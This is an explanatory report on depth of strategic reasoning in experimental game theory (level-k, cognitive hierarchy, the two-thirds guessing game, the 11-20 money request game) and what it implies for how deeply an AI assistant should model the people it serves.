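# How deeply an AI assistant should model the reasoning of the people it serves

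## Steps of reasoning and the assistant's problem

Depth of reasoning, a term from experimental game theory, is the number of steps of "what will the other do, given what they expect of me?" that a person takes before acting. Economists study it in games between strangers, where most people stop after a step or two. It also matters for an AI assistant, which has to work out what someone wants from what they say and do. The same words can mean different things depending on how much thought the speaker gave to the listener.

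Suppose a user writes, "Rename the files in the 2025 folder. Only the 2025 folder, the one on the shared drive, not 2024. Again: 2025 only." One mention would have been enough, but perhaps the user just writes like that. People often over-describe things, and listeners seem to make little of it. In the experiments in *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences*, listeners noticed the longer descriptions of a talker who used needless adjectives, but drew no wider conclusion about how informative that talker was. But surplus detail can also be deliberate. *Developmental Changes in Children's Processing of Redundant Modifiers in Definite Object Descriptions* gives the example of a mother who tells her son to be careful with "the big wine gum" when there is only one wine gum in front of him. He does not need the word "big" to find the sweet, so he can work out that she is warning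 him about choking. If the user's repetition is also deliberate, it means that something in the 2024 folder must not change.

The repetition might also be a prompting technique. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the effect of entering a whole prompt twice. When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 pairings of model and benchmark, and never significantly reduced it. When the models reasoned step by step, it made little difference (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties). A user who repeats a prompt for this reason is thinking about how the assistant works, but isn't trying to tell it anything about the 2024 folder.

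An assistant that assumes too much depth will read a hidden message into something the user does out of habit. It may stop to ask what is wrong with the 2024 folder, or start to suspect the user's motives. If it assumes too little, it will treat three sentences as one instruction and miss the warning. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) describes both errors: an agent that reasons shallowly may miss another's malicious intent, and one that reasons deeply during a cooperative task can come to believe in harm that nobody intends. Deciding how much depth is right first requires a way to count it.

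### Two thirds of the average

The standard way to count steps of reasoning comes from a guessing game. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had 15 to 18 people in a classroom each write down a number from 0 to 100. The prize of 20 German marks went to whoever came closest to the average number multiplied by a fraction that everyone knew. In the best-known version, the fraction is two thirds.

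A player who gives no thought to the others picks at random or picks a number that stands out, and in the model, these guesses average 50. This assumed starting behaviour is called level-0. A player who expects everyone else to behave this way should guess 33.3, which is two-thirds of 50. That guess is a best response, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the other party will do. (Strictly, the player's own number pulls the average down a little, so with 15 players the target is 32.6, but Nagel saw no sign that anyone tried to work this out.) A player who expects the others to guess 33.3 should guess 22.2, and one who expects 22.2 should guess 14.8. After n steps, the guess is 50 × (2/3)ⁿ.

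This is the level-k model, in which a level-k player best responds to the belief that everyone else is at level k minus 1. The guesses approach 0 but never reach it, and after ten steps the guess is still about 0.9. Zero is the game's only equilibrium, the one outcome in which every player best responds to what the others actually do. If everyone chose the same higher number, each player would do better by guessing lower.

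The count of steps depends on the assumption that players start from 50. A game theorist could start from 100 instead. No average can exceed 100, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense, so none above 44.4 does either, and so on. Someone who guesses 44 has taken two steps from 100 but less than one from 50. Similarly, before an assistant can say how far a user has reasoned, it needs some idea of how that user would write or act without thinking about the assistant.

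A player's guess reflects her beliefs about the other players as well as her own ability, so it doesn't measure intelligence. She may follow the reasoning all the way to 0 and still guess 22 because she expects the others to stop at 33.

### Mixing the levels

Level-k players assume that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than they do. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) replaces this assumption with a more plausible one. Each player best responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, judging the relative sizes of those groups correctly but overlooking anyone who reasons as deeply or more deeply.

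Camerer and colleagues use a Poisson distribution for the share of players at each level. The share at level k is e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!, where τ is the average number of steps. They chose this distribution because each further step puts more load on working memory, so the ratio of players at one level to players at the level below should fall as the levels rise. In a Poisson distribution that ratio is τ/k, which shrinks as k grows. They report that an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. With that average, about 22 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2, 13 per cent at level 3 and 7 per cent at higher levels.

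A level-1 player considers only level-0 players and guesses 33.3, as before. A level-2 player considers levels 0 and 1, which together make up about 56 per cent of the population. Within that group, 40 per cent are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. The level-2 player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7, compared with 22.2 in the level-k model. Continuing the calculation gives the following.

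| Level | Share of players (τ = 1.5) | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The level-k guesses keep falling, while the cognitive hierarchy guesses level off because each new level adds only a small group to the mixture and so hardly changes what a player believes. Camerer and colleagues conclude that, beyond some depth, a player gains nothing by thinking harder.

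Thinking harder can also lose money, because the best guess depends on how many steps of reasoning the other players take. The average guess in the cognitive hierarchy population is 33.5, which makes 22.3 the winning number. A player who follows the level-k recipe for two steps guesses 22.2, which is almost exactly right. Two more steps give 9.9, which is well off, and the equilibrium answer of 0 is even further away.

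The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models describe people's choices and should not be read as descriptions of their thoughts. In *Eye Movements in Strategic Choice*, Stewart, Gächter and colleagues (2015) tracked the eyes of 54 students as they played simple two-person games. Both models accounted well for what the students chose, but not for how long they took or where they looked. The eye movements fitted better with a gradual accumulation of evidence about payoff differences. An assistant that places a user at level 2 has therefore learned something about the user's behaviour, but not about what the user was thinking.

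### A game in which both sides want the same thing

In the guessing game, one player's win is everybody else's loss, whereas a user and an assistant are ideally on the same side. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models their situation as a common-payoff game, in which all parties receive the same payoff. Only the human knows what the payoff depends on, so the robot starts with a range of possible aims and has to narrow it down by watching her. Neither side gains by deceiving the other, but how deeply each reasons about the other still matters, because the human's best action depends on what the robot will conclude from it.

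In their worked example, a human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumes she simply made what she prefers concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the same robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. The same calculation for other values of θ shows that making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554. A human who ignores the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

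Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give names to the characters in this story, and the characters fit on a single ladder:

- Level 0 is the literal human, who simply pursues her aim without considering what an observer will infer. At θ = 0.49 she makes two staples.
- Level 1 is the literal assistant, which interprets behaviour as if the human were literal.
- Level 2 is the teaching human, who chooses actions partly to show the assistant what she wants. At θ = 0.49 she makes one of each.
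- Level 3 is the teaching-aware assistant, which interprets behaviour as if the human were teaching. When it sees one of each, it infers that she is close to indifferent, where the literal assistant would infer that she is exactly so.

Milli and Dragan call both teaching types "pedagogic", and other papers call the level-3 assistant "pragmatic". The levels could continue, with humans on the even ones and assistants on the odd ones. Milli and Dragan require only that the human, when paired with the literal assistant, does at least as well by teaching as by acting literally. She does not have to find the single most informative action.

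Each assistant on the ladder is the best response to the human directly below it, so the assistant should reason one step beyond the person it serves. A deeper assistant is not automatically better. With a literal human, no assistant can expect to do better than the literal assistant, which is by definition the best response to that human. The literal assistant may do worse with a teaching human, for whom the best response is the level 3 assistant.

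The office supplies example shows what happens when an assistant assumes more steps of reasoning than the human uses. A literal human with θ = 0.49 makes two staples. The literal assistant leaves every value below 0.5 open, including the true one. The teaching-aware assistant reasons that anyone so near the middle would have made one of each, so it wrongly rules out everything from 0.446 to 0.5. The error does no harm in this game, because both assistants go on to make 90 staples, but an assistant with a finer range of options could act on it. Milli and Dragan also compared how much harm the two mismatches do in general.

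### Planning ahead and making mistakes

Planning depth, the number of their own moves a person thinks ahead, is easy to confuse with depth of reasoning. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, studied it with a phone puzzle in which players traced a path through a grid to collect every gem without passing through the same point twice. On some grids, players can head for the nearest gem each time. On others, that leads to a dead end, and they have to plan up to eight gems ahead. The 65 people in the analysis tended to plan as far as the grid required and no further. The puzzle involves no one else to reason about, so a player who plans eight gems ahead is still at level 0.

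The user with the two folders might likewise be protecting the 2024 folder because next month's audit will need the old file names. The user could plan ahead in this way without thinking about how the assistant will read the message.

People also make random errors, which counting steps of reasoning will not explain. The user may have pasted a sentence twice by accident, and a guess of 60 in the guessing game may come from a slip in arithmetic. Game theorists have a separate model for this, quantal response equilibrium, in which players hold accurate beliefs about one another but choose noisily. Camerer and colleagues point out that players above level 0 in their own model do the opposite, responding exactly to wrong beliefs. Models of people can include both limited reasoning and noisy choice. The expert board-game player simulated in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about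 new games* searches about five moves deep, and a separate setting controls how random its choices are.

An assistant must assume how noisy a person's choices are, however many steps of reasoning it attributes to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated human teach a robot, and varied how close to optimal the robot assumed the human to be. A robot that assumed the human acted purely at random learned nothing from the human's actions. One that assumed perfection could not distinguish between the many aims that would lead to the same action. The robot did best with an assumption in between.

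### How papers number the levels

The research literature numbers the types on this ladder differently. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean attributing beliefs, aims and intentions to others, and count its "order" by how deeply these are nested. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) gives "depth of mentalising", or DoM, as another name for the higher orders ("I think that you think that I think").

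Some papers start the DoM count at minus one. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend who fails to wave back in the street because he has not seen you. He is acting "without any regard to you", which the paper labels DoM(−1) and this report calls level 0. Someone at the paper's DoM(0) already tries to work out what another person is like from that person's behaviour. Milli and Dragan number humans and robots separately, so their robot 1, the teaching-aware assistant, is at level 3 in this report.

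| Level here | Type | Milli and Dragan | Same position in Alon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Literal human | H₀ | DoM(−1) |
| 1 | Literal assistant | R₀ | DoM(0) |
| 2 | Teaching human | H₁ | DoM(1) |
| 3 | Teaching-aware assistant | R₁ | DoM(2) |

The last column matches position, not motive. Alon and colleagues simulate agents that bargain over how to split a sum of money, so the DoM(1) agent uses what it knows about its partner's reasoning to mislead the partner. A human who is teaching would use the same knowledge to inform.

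## How many steps people take in one-shot games

Economists study depth of reasoning mostly in games that people play only once, or in a series without learning their results. Players who have never seen the others choose can only predict their choices by reasoning about them. In these experiments, most people take between one and three steps. It is harder to say how many people take each number of steps, because researchers can infer that number from a choice only by assuming where the reasoning started.

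### The 11–20 game

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed a game that makes players' levels of reasoning unusually easy to identify. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also receives a bonus of 20 shekels.

Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, the largest amount. Someone who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19 and collects 39. Someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. A player's level is therefore 20 minus the request.

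This reading also holds under some other assumptions. If level-0 players chose at random instead, they would ask for 20 one time in ten, so asking for 19 would bring 19 + 20/10 = 21 shekels on average, still more than the certain 20. Players also don't have to be sure of the other player's level. Suppose a player thinks that a share p of people ask for 19 and the rest ask for 20. Asking for 18 brings 18 + 20p on average and asking for 19 brings 19 + 20(1 − p), so 18 is better whenever p is above 52.5 per cent.

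Arad and Rubinstein gave this game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. Other students played one of two variants. In the "cycle" variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11, which makes 20 more attractive. In the "costless" variant, every number below 20 guarantees the same 17 shekels, so a second or third step costs no more than the first.

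| Request | Steps from 20 | Basic game (108 students) | Cycle variant (72) | Costless variant (53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 11 to 16 | 4 to 9 | 20% | 8% | 15% |

In the basic game, 74 per cent of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. In equilibrium, half of all requests would be for 15 or 16, but only 7 per cent of the students chose those numbers. The cost of each step does not explain why they stopped, since few went past three steps in the costless variant either. Making 20 more attractive led to shallower reasoning, presumably because more students expected the other player to settle for 20. Lindner and Sutter's *Level-k Reasoning and Time Pressure in the 11-20 Money Request Game* repeated the game and also found very limited depth of reasoning.

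After the students had chosen, Arad and Rubinstein asked them to explain their requests. Nearly all of those who asked for 18 or 19 described the steps expected for their number, as did 77 per cent of those who asked for 17. Students who asked for less than 17 often wrote that they had guessed. A request for 14 counts as six steps, but in the basic game only one student described four steps and nobody described more. An assistant that counted steps from the requests alone would have credited students who guessed low numbers with the deepest reasoning.

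### One guess, several readings

The evidence from the guessing game is less clear. In Nagel's two-thirds version, the first guesses of 67 players averaged 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses fell within the bands Nagel drew around the level-k model's predictions for one step (30 to 37) and two steps (20 to 25), and few fell between those bands. Across all versions of the game, only 6 to 10 per cent of players took three or more steps. Two thirds of the actual average was about 25, so players who took two steps guessed close to the best possible number.

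Nagel also checked that players start from 50 and not from 100, using a version where the target was four thirds of the average. If players started from 100, guesses should pile up there, because they could go no higher. The median guess was 66, almost exactly one step up from 50.

The same clusters appear in much larger samples. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) describes contests that Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (2002) ran with more than 7,500 readers of the *Financial Times*, *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* and *Expansión*. Guesses spiked near 33, 22 and 15, the numbers for one, two and three steps.

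The spikes show that many people reason in steps, but not how many steps a particular person took. Someone who guesses 22 may have got there in several ways:

| How the player reasons | Guess | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a favourite number | 22 | 0 |
| Expects unthinking players to average 33, and best responds | 22 | 1 |
| Expects everyone else to be at level 1, starting from 50 | 22.2 | 2 |
| Best responds to a cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps | 22.8 | 4 |
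| Rules out guesses above 66.7, expects the rest to average 33.3, and best responds | 22.2 | One round of elimination |

The last player reasons differently from the level-2 player, because she works out which guesses could make sense at all and never imagines an unthinking opponent. Crawford and colleagues point out that in this game her rule always gives the same guess as a level-k rule. More players would not help separate the two rules, but different games can.

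### Following one person through many games

Stahl and Wilson had each subject play 10 or 12 games without feedback. Each game was a table of payoffs in which both players chose one of three actions. They then calculated which type best explained each subject's whole series of choices. In their 1994 experiment, they could place 35 of 40 people in a single type with at least 90 per cent probability. According to Crawford and colleagues, 18 were at level 2, 8 were at level 1 and 9 played the equilibrium with some noise.

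For *On Players′ Models of Other Players* (1995), Stahl and Wilson ran a similar experiment but allowed more types, including a "worldly" player who best responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. They placed 38 of 40 people. Of these, 17 were worldly, 9 were at level 1, 6 were at level 0, and 5 played the noisy equilibrium. Only 1 was at level 2, far fewer than before, although the games were much the same. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type fits the data too flexibly, since it assumes that players know as much about the others as the researchers who estimated the mixture. Either way, the number of people placed at a level depends on which other types the researcher allows.

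Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) made the types easier to tell apart. In their two-person guessing games, each player has her own range of allowed guesses and her own target, and she earns more the closer her guess is to her target times the other player's guess. In one example from Crawford and colleagues, the first player may guess from 300 to 500 and has a target of 0.7, while the second may guess from 100 to 900 and has a target of 1.5.

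A level-1 first player expects a random guess from the second, which averages 500, and so guesses 0.7 × 500 = 350. A level-1 second player expects an average of 400 and guesses 600. A level-2 first player expects that 600 and guesses 420. The other types follow in the same way:

| Type | First player's guess | Second player's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 350 | 600 |
| Level 2 | 420 | 525 |
| Level 3 | 367.5 | 630 |
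| One round of elimination | 420 | 600 |
| Equilibrium | 500 | 750 |

If the first player guesses 420, she could be at level 2 or using elimination, but in the second player's position the two rules give 525 and 600. A handful of such games is therefore enough to tell the types apart, and a player is very unlikely to hit a type's exact number repeatedly by luck.

Costa-Gomes and Crawford had 88 people play 16 of these games and could identify some players' depth very precisely. The guesses of 43 players matched one type to within half a point in at least seven games. Twenty were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, and 8 played the equilibrium. Hardly anyone used elimination. The remaining players fitted less well, and after a stricter test the researchers left 33 of the 88 (more than a third) unclassified, mostly because their guesses had no visible pattern.

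### Where the reasoning starts

In the money game, 20 is an obvious place to start. Many situations have no obvious starting point, and a wrong assumption about level 0 then distorts every level above it. The best-known case is hide-and-seek, in which one player chooses a place to hide and the other a place to look. Some places have labels that stand out, like the B in the row A, B, A, A. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) explained people's choices by assuming that level-0 players favour these places. On that assumption, many players were at levels 3 and 4, which would mean that people reason unusually deeply in hide-and-seek.

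Arad and Rubinstein doubt this result because Penczynski later studied the arguments players gave for their choices and found that they had no common starting point and that few went more than two steps from their own. In four separate experiments, Wolff (2017) measured which places people notice. The model no longer explained how people hide and seek when any of these measurements was used as level 0. A modified version fit hide-and-seek but failed in a related game in which players try not to match each other. The high levels may well have come from the assumption about level 0.

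Burchardi and Penczynski got more direct evidence about where people's reasoning starts by having teams of two discuss their decisions in writing. Crawford and colleagues report that in the guessing game, more than half of these players reasoned from some idea of how unthinking people, or level 0, would choose. Most of those players assumed random choice, but not all. This casts doubt on researchers' usual assumption that everyone in a population has the same level 0 in mind.

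One remedy is to learn level 0 from data, but this can hide the reasoning that a researcher wants to count. GameNet, a neural network that predicts choices, first learns level-0 behaviour and then adds steps of reasoning. D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) proved in *ElementaryNet* that the first stage is flexible enough to reason strategically by itself. It can, for example, predict that the opponent will go for the highest possible payoff and then respond to that prediction, so a player whom GameNet treats as level 0 may already have taken a step of reasoning.

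D'Eon and colleagues built a second network whose level 0 cannot include a step of strategic reasoning. For each outcome of the game, it first merges the two players' payoffs into single numbers, which loses the information needed to both predict an opponent and respond well. Without added steps of reasoning, this network predicted human choices far worse than GameNet. When both networks could add steps, they did equally well. So people in these data do respond to one another, and a model can represent this without including a step of strategic reasoning in level 0.

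The new network also did just as well when its level 0 used only simple rules, such as choosing the action with the highest possible payoff, the best worst-case payoff, the fairest outcome or the largest total payoff for both players. The behaviour of people who follow these rules is far from random, even though they are not reasoning about anyone else's choice.

### How far the average moves

Camerer and colleagues recommend 1.5 as the average number of steps, which summarises estimates that vary a good deal. Across 24 sets of guessing-game data, their estimates of the average range from 0 to 4.9, with a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.3. Across 60 other estimates, mostly from games with two to four actions, the median is 1.55 and the middle half lies between 0.98 and 2.21.

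The estimated number of steps varies partly with who is playing. It is 1.0 for a group of 20 chief executives, 1.1 for 33 people aged about 80, 1.6 for high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers, 3.0 for newspaper readers who chose to enter a contest, and 3.7 for game theorists. Many of these groups are small, so the exact order means little. The estimates also change with incentives and opponents, even for the same person.

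The money game shows that a single average can be badly wrong for a particular game. If the average is 1.5, a level-3 player in the cognitive hierarchy expects about 41 per cent of the others to ask for 19 and 31 per cent to ask for 18. Her best request is 18, the same as a level-2 player's. The best request first drops to 17 at level 5, and only about 2 per cent of players are at level 5 or above, yet 32 per cent asked for 17 in the experiment. Arad and Rubinstein found that an average of 2.36 fits their data best.

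The two models also differ on whether level-0 players exist. A Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5 puts 22 per cent of people at level 0. In the two-person guessing games, random guessing was a serious alternative explanation for the choices of at most 11 per cent of players. Crawford and colleagues conclude that level-0 players exist mainly in the minds of level-1 players, who use them as a simple picture of everyone else.

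### Evidence beyond the choice itself

Where a player looks gives separate evidence of her level. In a game laid out as a table of payoffs, a level-1 player needs to look only at her own. A level-2 player needs the other player's payoffs to predict what a level-1 opponent will do, and then her own payoffs against that move. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2001) hid the payoffs on a screen, and players uncovered them with the mouse. According to Stewart and colleagues' summary of that work, levels 1 and 2 best fitted the players' searches and choices. Players trained in game theory searched differently, which suggests that the others were not using its methods. Crawford and colleagues add that search records from the two-person guessing games fit the level-k model better than the cognitive hierarchy model, because a cognitive hierarchy player would need to look up more than most people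 did.

Stewart and colleagues' own eye-tracking results, which fitted neither model, weaken this evidence. A simple count of how often a player's gaze moved between payoffs predicted the choice fairly well, even when the comparison was of no strategic use. A player who looks at her opponent's payoffs is therefore not necessarily working out what the opponent will do.

Asking people what they expect can also mislead. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games and say what they thought the other player would do. Most people stated beliefs close to a level-2 player's, but most of their choices were close to a level-1 player's. An assistant that asked a user what she expected it to do could therefore place her one level too high.

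None of this explains why people stop where they do. They may be unable to reason further, or they may think the other players won't. Arad and Rubinstein favour the second explanation for the money game, where another step only means subtracting one. Crawford and colleagues lean the same way but consider the evidence inconclusive.

*Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Grehl and Tutić, 2015) used a logic puzzle to separate the two explanations. Each player is an X or an O and can see everyone's type except her own. All the players know that there is at least one X. In each round, they say which type they are or that they don't know. A player who sees no X knows that she is the X. If she sees one X, she waits a round. If that person says he doesn't know, he must see a second X, who can only be her. Each additional X she sees adds another step of reasoning.

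The 269 participants played both with one another and with a computer. They knew the computer reasoned perfectly, so they had no reason to doubt its ability and stop early. Grehl and Tutić concluded that the participants' own ability limited their reasoning, and that beliefs about the other players explained none of the shortfall. The steps in this puzzle are much harder than subtracting one shekel, so both explanations may be right, each for a different kind of game.

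### What predicts choices in new games

A model can fit one experiment well and fail on the next, so researchers also compare how well models predict games they were not fitted to. The strongest simple models combine steps of reasoning with noisy choice. In one such model, the quantal cognitive hierarchy, a player's chance of choosing an action is proportional to e^(λu), where u is the action's expected payoff. The player chooses at random when λ is 0 and picks the best action more reliably as λ grows. D'Eon and colleagues note that Wright and Leyton-Brown improved such models by replacing random level-0 play with simple rules like those above.

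The largest comparison, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024), covers 93,460 choices in 2,416 two-player, two-action games. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these choices directly, then scored every other model on a scale where 0 is the accuracy of random prediction and 100 is the network's accuracy.

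| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 24 |
| Level 1, with noise and aversion to risk | 82 |
| Level 2, with noise that varies from game to game | 96 |
| Mixture of levels, with both the mixture and the noise varying from game to game | 97 |

A model with one step of reasoning and some noise predicts people's choices far better than equilibrium does. Letting the noise differ between games closes most of the remaining gap, and letting depth vary too adds only one point. Zhu and colleagues found that choices were noisier in games with features such as difficult trade-offs or a longer chain of reasoning to equilibrium. People also took longer over these games and were less sure of their answers, though both correlations were modest (0.21 and 0.24).

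These results count against a pure level-k model, in which everyone above level 0 responds perfectly. They are weaker evidence about depth of reasoning, because players at different levels often make the same choice when there are only two actions. A model can therefore assign players the wrong level and still predict their choices well. The guessing games reveal depth better because each level corresponds to a different number.

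A cognitive hierarchy model also needs an average depth before it can predict anything. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes the need to fix that average in advance as the model's key limitation. The problem arose in the paper's 1,500 new games, many of which were slightly reworded versions of the money game. An assistant that meets a new user would also have to assume a depth in advance.

### A starting estimate for an assistant

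Very different populations can share the usual average of 1.5 steps. The people whom Costa-Gomes and Crawford could match exactly to a level averaged 1.51 steps, with 57 per cent at level 1, 34 per cent at level 2 and 9 per cent at level 3. A population that follows a Poisson distribution with almost the same average has 22 per cent at level 0 and 19 per cent at level 3 or above. An assistant that treated everyone as level 1 would be wrong about 43 per cent of the first population and 67 per cent of the second. It does better to start by spreading its belief over the low levels, with little weight beyond level 3.

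The assistant cannot copy the shares directly, however, because level 0 means something different in the two settings. In most of these games, a level-0 player chooses at random, whereas a literal human pursues an aim. We therefore can't infer how many users are literal from how few people play games at random. The assistant also has to allow for users like the 33 unclassified players, whose choices may not reveal any level.

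## Why the same person reasons more deeply in some settings

Researchers who followed the same people from game to game found little sign that each person has a characteristic depth of reasoning. How deeply someone reasons depends a good deal on the game and on whom, or what, she thinks she is playing. An assistant that starts with an estimate for the whole population therefore probably can't improve on it by working out a user's level once, perhaps from a quiz or old emails, and using that level from then on.

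### The same people in different games

In *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) had 116 students play ten games without feedback. Six were two-person guessing games like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford, and four were new "undercutting" games. In the first undercutting game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking 4 if the other's number is above 4, or exactly one less than the other's number if it is 4 or below. A level-1 player picks 4, which is the best pick against a random player. A level-2 player picks 3, a level-3 player picks 2, and anyone who reasons further picks 1.

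If depth of reasoning were a fixed trait, a student would reason at the same level in any two games. Her levels would sometimes match even if depth were random, because some levels are common.

| Games compared | Same level in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games against all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

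A student's level in one undercutting game therefore helps to predict her level in another, but not her level in the guessing games. Students' rankings didn't carry over between the two kinds of game either. When Georganas and colleagues compared pairs of students, the one who reasoned more deeply in one kind of game reasoned less deeply in the other in 25 per cent of cases, and more deeply in both in 23 per cent. The rest were ties.

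The students also took five short tests before playing, including IQ questions and a memory test. None predicted levels in both kinds of game. The closest evidence of a link with theory of mind came from a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Students at levels 0 and 1 in the undercutting games did worse on it, but scores were unrelated to level in the guessing games.

Part of this inconsistency could be measurement error, since a single choice is a noisy sign of a person's level. Cooper, Fatas and colleagues, in *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, designed 20 games to address this. In four of them, two players each name a price from 110 to 200, in steps of 10. The player with the lower price earns that price, and the other earns either 20 or 80 per cent of it. This percentage can differ between the two players.

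A level-1 player thinks the other player ignores everything, so she responds only to her own share. If she expects random prices, she should name 110 when her share is 20 per cent and 170 when it is 80 per cent, because being undercut costs her little when her share is high. A level-2 player wants to be just below the other's price whatever her own share is, so she responds only to the other's share, naming 110 if it is 20 per cent and 160 if it is 80 per cent. Researchers can therefore tell the two levels apart by changing one share at a time and seeing whether the player's price changes.

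Only about 20 per cent of participants clearly followed one of these patterns within a given class of games. Hardly anyone kept to the same level across the three classes where the test works. Even when Cooper and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for noisy choices, it assigned 89 per cent of people to types that switch levels. About half of these switched from one game to the next, and the others switched only between classes.

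The group as a whole was much more predictable. Cooper and colleagues fitted a model to four classes of games and could use it to predict the overall pattern of choices in the fifth. This predictability has limits. In the study by Georganas and colleagues, the share of students at level 1 ranged from 37 to 71 per cent across the six guessing games.

The way an experimenter introduces a game may also affect how deeply players reason. Only 14 per cent of guesses in the study by Georganas and colleagues exactly matched a level or the equilibrium, compared with 49 per cent in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had given longer instructions and excluded anyone who failed a test on calculating best responses. Georganas and colleagues suspect that this preparation prompted more players to reason in steps. They suggest that people have several rules of thumb for games, including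 step-by-step reasoning, and that the setting influences which one they use.

### Another step while it pays

A model that lets people's levels of reasoning vary freely can fit any set of choices but can't predict the next one. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2016) propose a rule for when levels should change. A person acts as if she weighs the effort of each further step of reasoning against its value. The effort depends on her ability, and the value depends on the payoffs. She stops at the first step that takes more effort than it is worth, even if later steps would be easy. Alaoui and Penta call the number of steps she has taken her cognitive bound.

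Alaoui and Penta apply this to a version of the money game in which players who choose the same number each get ten extra tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player considers the effort of the first five steps equivalent to losing 5, 10, 30, 60 and 100 tokens, and that each step is worth as much to her as the bonus for choosing one less than the other player. With a bonus of 20, she takes two steps and understands the game well enough to choose 18. With a bonus of 80, she takes four steps and could choose 16.

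But she won't necessarily choose 16. If she expects her opponent to take only one step and choose 19, her best response is 18, whatever the bonus. If she thinks her opponent reasons more deeply than she does, she reasons as far as she can. So she plays at her own bound or one level above what she expects of her opponent, whichever is lower. If she chooses 18, an observer can't tell whether she was limited by her own bound or by her expectation of her opponent.

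Alaoui and Penta tested these predictions by changing the bonus and the opponent. They divided students by field of study or test score, and told them which group their opponent came from. Students took more steps when the bonus was larger and when they faced a group they believed to be more sophisticated. The opponent's group mattered more when the bonus was small.

A student may expect little of an opponent from the other group, but the opponent may expect a lot of her and reason harder as a result. Alaoui and Penta therefore ran another treatment, in which students played against numbers that members of the other group had chosen when playing one another. The results again fitted the model, which suggests that people also consider what their opponents think of them.

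The model can also make predictions across games. Alaoui and Penta set a single free parameter using one game from an earlier paper by Goeree and Holt, and the model's predictions came close to the results of that paper's other games. Cooper and colleagues found that people were more likely to reason at higher levels when doing so paid more. The higher payoffs did not make individuals any more consistent, so incentives explain some of the variation but leave much of it unexplained.

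General ability does not explain the rest in any simple way. In *Depth of reasoning in the 11-20 game* (2024), financial professionals chose lower numbers than students, although both groups did about equally well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers. In Alaoui and Penta's model, the professionals could have chosen lower numbers because experience made the steps easier for them or because they expected more of their opponents.

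### Changing the opponents

Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, studied how opponents affect students' guesses in the two-thirds guessing game, with 329 undergraduates in groups of eight. Some students played against one another. Others played against seven economics graduate students trained in such games, or against seven computers that picked numbers at random, as the instructions explained.

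Guesses shifted towards deeper reasoning against the graduate students and shallower reasoning against the computers. Another 54 students made eight guesses each, for groups ranging from seven computers to seven graduate students. Those who reasoned at all reasoned more deeply as graduate students replaced computers.

The random computers also let Agranov and colleagues separate students' ability to reason from their beliefs about their opponents. Students didn't have to predict how these opponents would think, so anyone capable of at least one step of reasoning should have made the level-1 guess, in the low thirties. About half of the students seemed capable of this, and the proportion was much the same whoever the opponents were. Changing the opponents affected how deeply these students reasoned, while the rest kept guessing more or less at random.

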